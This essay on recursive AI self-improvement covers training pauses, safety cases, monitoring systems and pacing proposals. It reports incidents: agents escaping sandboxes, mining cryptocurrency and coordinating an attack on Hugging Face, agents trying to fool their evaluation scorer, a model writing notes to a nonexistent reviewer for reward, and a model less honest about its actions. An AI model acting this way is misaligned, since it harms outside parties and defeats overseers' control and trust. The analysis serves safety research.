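How fast a company improves its models is separate from who starts its projects. *Acceleration* is the current rate of improvement divided by an earlier rate. *Initiation* would be the share of projects that an AI system started without a person's request or a standing instruction.

Suppose a company used to complete 100 useful projects a year and now completes 200 of the same value with AI assistance. Its acceleration is 2, but its initiation is 0% because a researcher starts each project. At a second company, agents start half of the projects unasked, but none of their results are used in the next model. The second company's initiation is 50%, and it may well be slower than before because the agents use up computing power.

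METR estimates the first quantity at about 2 for Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the second. The lack of AL5 work and OpenAI's remark about priorities suggest that it is low, but confirming this would require a record of what triggered each project.

Acceleration may still lead to more initiation by AI later, even though it doesn't require any. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, ten of which a researcher spends deciding what to do. If AI cuts the other 90 hours to 40, the project goes twice as fast, and the decision takes up a fifth of the total time. If AI cuts them to ten, the decision takes up half. The faster the rest of the work becomes, the more a company gains by letting AI make that decision too.

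### When faster research feeds on itself

Even a lasting doubling of the pace would not show that the process had become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* puts the condition for that in a single number:

R = χa/σ

The *recursive gain*, a, is how strongly better AI could raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing limited it. *Operational closure*, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives evaluation, integration and training and reaches a successor. The quantity σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. The effect of an extra improvement grows over successive rounds when R is above 1 and fades when R is below 1.

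One of the paper's scenarios starts with a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2. Then R = 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75, so each gain leads, roughly speaking, to another three-quarters as large, and the effect dies away. If the company makes its code review faster and more reliable, so that χ rises to 0.75, R becomes 0.75 × 3/2 = 1.125 and gains begin to amplify. A person might start every project both before and after this change.

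If the company instead let agents start their own projects, and more of the results failed evaluation, χ might fall to 0.4, which would make R 0.6. The process would be more autonomous but less self-amplifying.

Who starts the projects could also matter by affecting delay. The paper shows that when R is above 1, a small extra gain cannot grow faster than ln R/τ a year, where τ is the time, in years, before an improvement makes later research more productive. With R = 1.125 and a delay of half a year, the gain would take at least 2.9 years to double, however much computing power the company had. If waiting for people to approve and start projects added two weeks to the delay, R would not change, but the minimum doubling time would rise to about 3.2 years.

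Self-amplification may also be brief. In the paper's scenario, χ rises as the AI improves, but σ rises too, so R rises from 0.75 to a peak of about 1.06 and then falls below 1 again. Even with this modest effect, the model reaches its marker for general AI in about 13 years instead of 24. The values are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them at a real company. METR's figure of 1.9 can't replace those measurements, because in this model more computing power or human effort could speed up progress without changing R.

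METR looked for signs that progress was getting harder and saw no evidence of major limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of those limits changed several times as it received more information, and it is not very confident in its conclusion.

### The six decisions at a frontier company

A frontier company, one that builds the most advanced models, runs thousands of short loops in which agents write and test code, whereas the engineer's overnight run is a single loop. The company's loops are part of projects that last weeks, and those projects feed into training runs that last months. Who makes a decision depends on whether it concerns a loop, a project or a training run.

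| Decision | Inside a project | For the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A researcher sets the task, and the agent often chooses the approach | Company leaders and researchers set priorities |
| Scorer | Tests that people chose, or a model acting as judge | People choose the benchmarks and safety tests |
| Resources | The agent spends a budget that someone gave it | Company leaders allocate computing power and staff |
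| Start | A person starts the project, and the agent starts many of the experiments | People start the training run |
| Acceptance | The agent keeps or drops results, and people review code | People decide what goes into the model and whether to release it |
| Stopping | The researcher, or the agent when it finishes | Company leaders |

AI has taken over the most work in the left-hand column, which probably also changed the most in the six months from February to August. The right-hand column rests mainly on the companies' own accounts, though it fits METR's earlier finding that four leading companies did not seem to let agents set priorities or spending. A person's name in a cell is also weak evidence of how much that person contributes. For example, a researcher who approves whatever Claude proposes has formally set the goal but may have had little influence on it.

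### Forecasts of a successor built without people

The Decoder summarises three possible futures that Anthropic has described. In the first, progress stalls, which Anthropic considers unlikely. In the second, AI keeps making research more efficient while people control its direction, so a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic believes it is on this path. The third is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was writing by 30 November that AI could not yet build its successor but might soon be able to.

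Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's index that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Such dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If the AL4 share went from 1% to 26% in six months and continued in a straight line, it would reach 50% in about February 2027 and 90% around the end of that year. If it followed an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it would pass 50% in October 2026 and 90% in early 2027. Two measurements are not enough to show which curve is right, or whether the harder tasks will take longer to automate.

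Forecasters have also been too cautious. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, had expected AI to speed up the work by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This is a good reason to take the short timelines seriously, but it doesn't make any particular extrapolation reliable.

All these extrapolations concern work at AL4, which people supervise. If the share reached 100%, Claude would lead every project at Anthropic, but people could still be choosing the problems. Building a successor without people would require AL5 work throughout, and Anthropic has recorded none so far. Even then, a person might make the separate decision to build the model, which includes committing a large part of the company's computing power to a training run that lasts for months.

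## Starting and pausing frontier training runs in 2026

A frontier training run starts only when someone commits computing power to it, and in 2026 the people with that authority also stopped runs. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted or postponed parts of their training in the second half of the year, and both describe this as their own decision. Governments had little part in it. When OpenAI delayed its model Astra in August, it voluntarily informed the White House, according to an official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

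The pauses affected two stages of training. In *pretraining*, the first stage, a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and uses *environments*, each of which consists of a practice task and a rule for scoring the model's attempts.

| What stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | For two weeks, announced on 18 August | Resumed under tighter security |
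| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | From late September to 1 October | Resumed without internet access |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | For several weeks in the summer | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Due to start in November | Postponed to January |

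### OpenAI's pauses

During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and decided case by case which work could safely resume. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human guidance.

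OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both developments as reasons for the August pause. The company used the two weeks to harden its training environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. OpenAI wrote those requirements and decided when it had met them.

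OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on customer products during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, still saw the pause as a good sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not delaying for a fixed period.

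The September pause was wider, covering the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It began after a research model in training exploited a misconfiguration in OpenAI's network and briefly gained limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but the Press Trust of India's report on the pause gives 20 September, which fits better with the other coverage. If the later date is right, the pause lasted about a week and a half, until reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October. By then, OpenAI had added safeguards and barred frontier training from the internet.

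The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on 24 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed. In the same week, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

OpenAI separately decided to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Among the six decisions, this one concerned acceptance. OpenAI rejected the result but hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model, so cancelling the release did not end the series of improvements.

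### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's summer pause also followed unauthorised actions by its models, in this case during cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company stopped using higher-risk environments to train unreleased models. During the pause, Anthropic built a program to detect attempts to escape from an environment. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed human review, and others were on hold until a better version of the program was ready.

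Anthropic had already intervened in its training twice that year. In February, it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month so that staff could rebuild the system behind them. An environment that had needed repairs could enter another training run only after a new review.

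The pretraining run was postponed as a precaution. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the main reasons were better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and no incident caused the delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

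Tech Trenches doubts how much this delay means, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see pretraining begin. The blog also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market listing documents on 26 October. That disclosure makes the delay more credible, since misleading investors in such documents carries legal risk, but it doesn't include what Anthropic must achieve before it can start.

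At the beginning of December, OpenAI was training frontier models again, and Anthropic planned to begin pretraining its next one in January. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), frontier training now has no live internet access, and a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

### Stopping a run and following what happens inside it

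The pauses are good evidence that people at both companies still controlled when large runs started and stopped. They seem to have had this control largely because they controlled the computing power. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could. The system trained a small model from scratch without further help, and when he asked it to improve the model, it tried various changes with some success. The model was far less capable than the system that trained it, which didn't surprise him given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. The system could carry out the steps of a training run, but it could not have given itself access to a frontier company's computers.

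It is less clear whether people could follow what happened during a run. A single reinforcement learning run includes a huge number of attempts and weight updates, and no person starts or approves each one. People can read only a tiny part of the record, so they depend on software to choose which part.

At OpenAI, detectors first look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. As BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* explains, other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the whole record and decide whether a person needs to see it. After the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model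 activity being monitored.

This system worked fairly well in September. It flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI also replayed its records of the July incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew about that incident, so the test is weaker evidence that the system would catch behaviour nobody has thought to look for.

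By the spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. During the April freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Automated monitors had flagged some faulty environments earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms. People at Anthropic had therefore started runs without knowing exactly what those runs would reward.

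A person's approval can also mean little if they have no basis for disagreeing. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail after a program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". He argues that if experienced judges are inclined to defer to a fairly simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it hard to disagree when a far more capable AI system reports that its successor is safe.

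### Safety cases before training

In late September, OpenAI described how it would make a *safety case* for training a new model, so that a frontier reinforcement learning run would need a justification before it went ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea from deployment to development, which includes training. This extension matters because the model in the September breach reached the internet during training, before a safety case for its release would have existed.

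A safety case begins with a claim and breaks it down into smaller claims that evidence can support. For a reinforcement learning run, the main claim might be that the model will not harm any system outside the company. Three smaller claims could support it:

- The model has no route to the internet. The evidence would be tests of the network and failed escape attempts by other strong models.
- If it escapes anyway, monitors will alert staff before it can do damage. Replays of earlier incidents would support this.
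- The model is unlikely to try. Here the evidence would come from tests of its behaviour at earlier points in training.

This example is invented, but it uses the kinds of safeguards that OpenAI describes. Setting them out this way shows a reviewer where to look for weaknesses. One misconfiguration like the one in September would refute the first claim, and the case would then depend on the other two.

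A safety case made before a training run may go out of date as the model changes during training. Evidence that a model rarely tried to escape last week doesn't prove much about the same model after another week of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's answer is to require evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It reported in November that it had introduced safety cases, and that an internal advisory group may review its decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company therefore both makes the argument and judges whether it is good enough. thezvi isn't sure that the proposal would suffice, but considers it "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI carries it out in full.

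### Conitzer's game

A safety case addresses one company's run, but each company also has to consider what its rivals will do. Conitzer models this as a game in which two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives only the player who starts a benefit of 1, but causes expected damage of r to each player. In the first version of the game, the damage adds up, so if both start, each suffers 2r.

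With r = 3/4, the payoffs are:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | A: −1/2, B: −1/2 | A: 1/4, B: −3/4 |
| **A holds back** | A: −3/4, B: 1/4 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B starts, A gets −1/2 by starting and −3/4 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 1/4 by starting and 0 by holding back. Starting is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both start and get −1/2 each, although both would get 0 if neither started.

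The result depends on r. In this version, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r whatever the other player does, so both start if r is below 1. When both start, each gets 1 − 2r, which is above zero only if r is below 1/2. There are then three possibilities:

- Below 1/2, both start and both gain.
- Between 1/2 and 1, both start and both lose.
- Above 1, neither starts, even without an agreement.

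Conitzer's second version assumes that two processes are no more dangerous than one. This could be true if either every such process would end in disaster or none would, and nobody knows which. With r = 3/2, a player who starts gets −1/2 whatever the other does. A player who holds back gets 0 if the other does too, and −3/2 if the other starts. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, so both holding back and both starting are *equilibria* (outcomes in which neither player can gain by changing course alone).

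Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a candle in either apartment will burn down the building. A person living there alone would never light one, but someone whose neighbour does might as well enjoy candles too. Conitzer thinks both neighbours could end up lighting candles out of habit, if they had safely lit small ones for years and then the shops began to sell only very large ones.

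He expects the truth to lie between the two versions. Suppose the second process adds half as much damage as the first, so the two together cause 1.5r. By the same arithmetic, both players start and gain if r is below 2/3, face a Prisoner's Dilemma if it is between 2/3 and 1, and face a Stag Hunt if it is between 1 and 2. Neither player starts if r is above 2.

The type of game affects what an agreement would need. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by breaking the agreement, so it must include a penalty. In a Stag Hunt, each player wants to keep the agreement as long as the other does, so reliable information about what the other is doing may be enough.

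The model leaves out a great deal, assuming that the players are alike and that each makes a single choice. Conitzer calls the single "button" a convenient abstraction, since some self-improvement processes would achieve little and real companies may never face such a sharp decision. Companies could create such a decision by agreeing on a clear red line.

It is also hard to estimate r. In October, Conitzer attended an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where his group tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The conditions ranged from fixing security flaws to deeply understanding how to align much more advanced systems. He thinks they differed so widely because some people pictured a stronger version of today's AI, while others pictured a system whose reasoning people could not understand at all. He concludes that nobody can call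 the process safe while its risks are so poorly understood.

### The case for coordinated pacing

Anthropic distinguishes between two kinds of pacing. Within a company, pacing means putting safety before speed when the two conflict. Across the industry, it means agreeing on ways to avoid a race in which everyone cuts corners. The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", which some of Anthropic's leaders also signed, called for more industry-wide coordination. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that AI progress should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also thinks development needs to slow down.

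The main argument for coordination is that a company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Axios notes that Anthropic had weakened an earlier pledge to pause unilaterally.

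By the end of November, both companies had made more specific proposals. OpenAI wants developers to agree on capability thresholds that their models may not cross until the developers have shown that their safeguards are sufficient. The first threshold would depend on whether people can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

Amodei proposes delaying the start of improvement cycles. Whenever Anthropic trains a model that sets a new high in capability, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help develop stronger ones. He also wants a law that could require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. The law would also let regulators block a training run they consider too dangerous, which would give a government a share in the decision to start.

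*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives a formula that can be used to estimate the likely effect of these waiting periods. In the earlier example, which uses invented values, a small gain took at least 2.9 years to double, and a two-week wait raised that minimum to about 3.2 years. A wait of 60 to 90 days would raise it to between 3.9 and 4.4 years. A company that already takes two weeks to put a new model to work would lose no time under the 14-day rule.

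### Objections to pacing

Critics who want more than pacing consider these waiting periods far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little isn't enough and the driver has to stop. He supposes that rapid self-improvement might take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the rule would delay that by 84 days.

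Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the US lead over China. He therefore wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments seek an international agreement. If China refused, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without the US losing its lead. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

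Others oppose any slowdown. Cheng (2026) observes in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that the companies' agreement ran into strong pressure to accelerate. Donald Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

Amodei's reasons for rejecting a full pause could also count against a slower pace. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. Someone who expects AI to cure serious diseases would see every month of delay as a loss. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay could use up an eighth or more of that lead. In Conitzer's terms, people who oppose any slowdown may believe that r is small, in which case both players gain by starting. They may also believe that the other player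 will start regardless.

A further objection is that nobody can check whether companies keep their promises. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts work on alignment, safety and security, and as Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic decides which research counts as exempt. Much research could be classified either way. A better method for detecting errors in a model's reasoning, for example, could make the model both safer and more capable. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside the companies with access similar to employees', and they would have to judge such cases project by project.

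## Agents that did more than they were started to do

OpenAI and Anthropic paused training runs that their own staff had started. No published report is known to describe a full example of an AI system starting an improvement cycle that nobody ordered. However, agents have restarted their own work, taken computing power and attacked outside companies without permission. In each case, a person had started the agent for some other purpose.

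### A script that relaunched itself

An early, small example is a system that Sakana AI, a Japanese company, built to automate machine learning research. It uses a language model to propose ideas, edit and run experiment code, and write up the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, reports that in one run it wrote code that made its experiment script relaunch itself. The number of running processes grew out of control until a person stepped in.

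In another run, an edit saved a copy of the trained model after every update, which filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making them faster. The system had very little sandboxing, so the limit was in code that it could edit, as the limits on model calls had been in STOP.

Nobody ordered the relaunch, but it wasn't an improvement cycle. The script ran again without a new version of the system to test, and the process had no way to keep a better version or discard a worse one.

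The system would probably have been bad at judging its own improvements anyway. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, found that coding errors kept it from carrying out five of twelve ideas, and that it often cycled through faulty versions of the same code. In one experiment, it was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one throughout, which made the results worthless. It also relied heavily on experiment templates written by people.

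### Cryptocurrency mining on training machines

The clearest case of an agent taking computing power without being asked involves ROME, a model developed by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on ROME, the researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. The violations recurred at irregular intervals, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. The agent had used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside computer. Neither action was requested in its tasks or needed to complete them.

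ROME had taken over part of the decision about resources, one of the six decisions. It did not use the resources to improve itself, and mining cryptocurrency left less computing power for its training. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* cautions that ROME did not consciously choose to mine. The researchers describe the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning.

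The agent's unauthorised actions prompted the researchers to change later training, but the researchers decided what the change would be. They collected records of unsafe behaviour, built test scenarios around them, and produced examples of safe behaviour for the model to learn from.

### What would count as a full cycle

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) provide a useful test for such cases in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*. They ask how far a system generates its own tasks, obtains feedback, and proposes, selects and applies updates without outside intervention, and whether the changes last. An agent that finds a way around a permission check has misbehaved once, but if it saves the method as a reusable skill, it has also changed how it will behave later.

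To start its own improvement cycle, an AI system would have to try out a change to itself and keep the result without a person's request or standing instruction. Neither the AI Scientist nor ROME tested and kept such a change, with or without a person's instruction.

A case that may be closer comes from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reports that agents, without human instruction, changed the model they were running on, which Irregular calls "agentic self-modification". Replacing the model would be a large change to an agent, bigger than most harness edits. It would amount to an improvement cycle if the agent also compared the two models and kept the one that did better. An agent that switched models because the first had stopped responding, for example, would only be repairing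 a fault. The report is a reason to investigate further, but it does not establish that an agent started an improvement cycle itself.

It also matters who suggested each step. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself onto new servers, and GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a researcher had suggested hiring someone, supplied the account, and operated the web browser, although the press reported that the model had hired a person spontaneously. GPT-4 itself came up with the lie that it had a vision impairment. A report that an agent "decided" to retrain itself would need the same check of who suggested what.

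Current agents seem to have the technical skills to run training jobs. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build agents, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol ran jobs that included pretraining and reinforcement learning on four GPUs, the chips used for training. The benchmark assigned all of these jobs, so they are little evidence of what an agent would do unasked.

The same runs suggest that some self-started cycles would be hard to notice. Pretraining kept all four GPUs busy for long stretches, while the job that improved a harness barely used its one GPU. Someone monitoring chip use would probably spot an unauthorised pretraining run but might miss an agent rewriting its own harness. The lack of a documented case is therefore better evidence against large training runs than against small edits.

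### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious overreach on record is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. It began with an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI set up the evaluation, chose the models and launched the agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

OpenAI had authorised each agent to attack an assigned program inside a sandbox. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. The company had also unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks.

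Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software service, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

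One agent acted as coordinator, dividing up the work and sending about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents had little time left, and others persuaded them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the group useful information. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

The 1,200 were at most 6% of the agents, given that "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. But of the 533 active on the message board while the attack was gathering pace, over 90% joined in. The overall share may therefore be low more because few agents found the board than because many would have refused.

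### Why the agents attacked

The agents were trying to pass the evaluation. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the codes that marked tasks as solved. They expected the scorer to read their records and reject any code they had obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

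The agents wrongly expected the scorer to check their records in a particular way, and much of their effort, including the attack, went into getting past that check.

Fortune (2026) and OpenAI's August technical report put more weight on a search for answers to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues' account seems more convincing, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible and would have had little use for a list of answers. Wijk and colleagues also had access to more than a thousand complete transcripts. On either account, the agents wanted a better result on an evaluation that people had given them.

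Hugging Face's investigation found no sign that the agents intended to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, an employee, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while exploring what it could do. But the agents ran code on 41 of the company's production machines, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

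### Who noticed and who responded

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack. It announced the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face had by then attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but could not identify the model.

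The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its research systems. A day later, the two companies compared the passwords they had found and realised they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believes there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

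OpenAI had had several chances to stop earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Its own report gives the details:

- By late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and accessing the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared service to communicate. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
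- On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the service crash. OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it, shut it down, and fixed several weaknesses.
- On 7 July, it resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. The managers in charge of responding to incidents had not grasped the importance of the message board.

A person therefore started the agents that carried out the attack, after other people had seen agents in the same evaluation break the rules. This would count as human control if all that mattered was who started the run. But the people who restarted the evaluations lacked information that others in the company already had.

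OpenAI also didn't stop the attack. Activity fell sharply by 12 July, partly because many of the agents had reached the end of their runs. After discovering its agents' role, OpenAI shut down the evaluation, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It paused training more widely in August and September. A kill switch failed in the September escape that led to one of these pauses, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

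### What OpenAI had authorised

The attack was not an improvement cycle, because the agents did not train a model, change their weights or install a new version of themselves. The six decisions still show where the agents went beyond what OpenAI had authorised.

| Decision | What OpenAI set up | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Break into one assigned program | Looked for a general way to pass, even on impossible tasks |
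| Scorer | An automatic scorer | Tried to find out how it worked and how to fool it |
| Resources | A sandbox and approved software packages | Used the internet, Hugging Face's machines and other people's accounts |
| Start | Launched the agents | Started joint projects of their own, including the attack |
| Acceptance | None, since the evaluation was not meant to change the models | Shared and reused methods that worked |
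| Stopping | OpenAI's staff could end the runs | Continued until their runs ended or they gave up |

OpenAI started the agents, but that did not authorise everything they did afterwards. Nobody at OpenAI had permission to attack Hugging Face, so nobody there could have given it to an agent. Similarly, in an improvement cycle, an engineer who starts an overnight run to improve a harness has not agreed to let the agent take over a colleague's machine, even if doing so would raise the score.

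The last entry in the acceptance row is the best reason to think the incident involved some self-improvement. The agents built shared tools, kept the methods that worked and passed them on to newcomers. Wijk and colleagues think this let them do things that a single agent of similar ability could not have done, even over a long run. If the message board counted as part of the harness, the agents had improved their own harness without being asked. But they did so to pass the evaluation. The improvements were in shared files that OpenAI could delete, and no agent transferred them to its own weights or to a successor.

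Agents may also have helped shape their own training without starting it. They first left notes for one another in May, during training runs that OpenAI had started. The research agents that set up a new message board on 8 July had been trained while the earlier board was available. If attempts that used the earlier board scored better, reinforcement learning could have made the model more likely to look for such a board again. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it.

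Wijk and colleagues could not settle the matter, because the earlier training incidents were outside the scope of their investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week of the attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, which could take weeks or months. An investigator looking for a self-started improvement cycle would need similar access to training runs.

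### Misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's agents broke through its controls, but in other cases someone had misconfigured the evaluation. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during such evaluations, which dated back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. According to Reuters, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

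A configuration error makes it harder to say how far an agent exceeded its instructions. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to break into every machine on a practice network, but has connected a real company's server to it by mistake. When the agent attacks that server, it follows her instructions exactly but does something she never intended. If the agent then realises that the server is real and continues, it goes beyond her intent in a second way, and correcting the network would not fix this second problem.

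Configuration can matter a great deal even when the agent is clearly at fault. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's harness and instructions could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. So the people who chose the evaluation's settings had made an attack much more likely, although they had good reason to test the model without its usual safeguards.

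Meta and Google have also disclosed misconfigured evaluations. Meta attributed its case to Irregular, its testing partner. When an outside tester configures the run, the tester and the company that owns the model may each have records that the other lacks.

The ROME case was simpler in this respect because the same team configured the run, owned the model, lost the computing power and published what had happened. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI configured the run and owned the models, but another company suffered most of the harm and was the first to disclose it.

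Other parties had also left openings that the agents used. Some of Hugging Face's users had exposed their passwords on the internet. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left a service open to anyone, and the agents ran code there. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that Modal's own platform was not compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Hugging Face users and the Modal customer had made the attack easier without knowing that OpenAI was running an evaluation.

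## Who is responsible when a cycle runs without a person present

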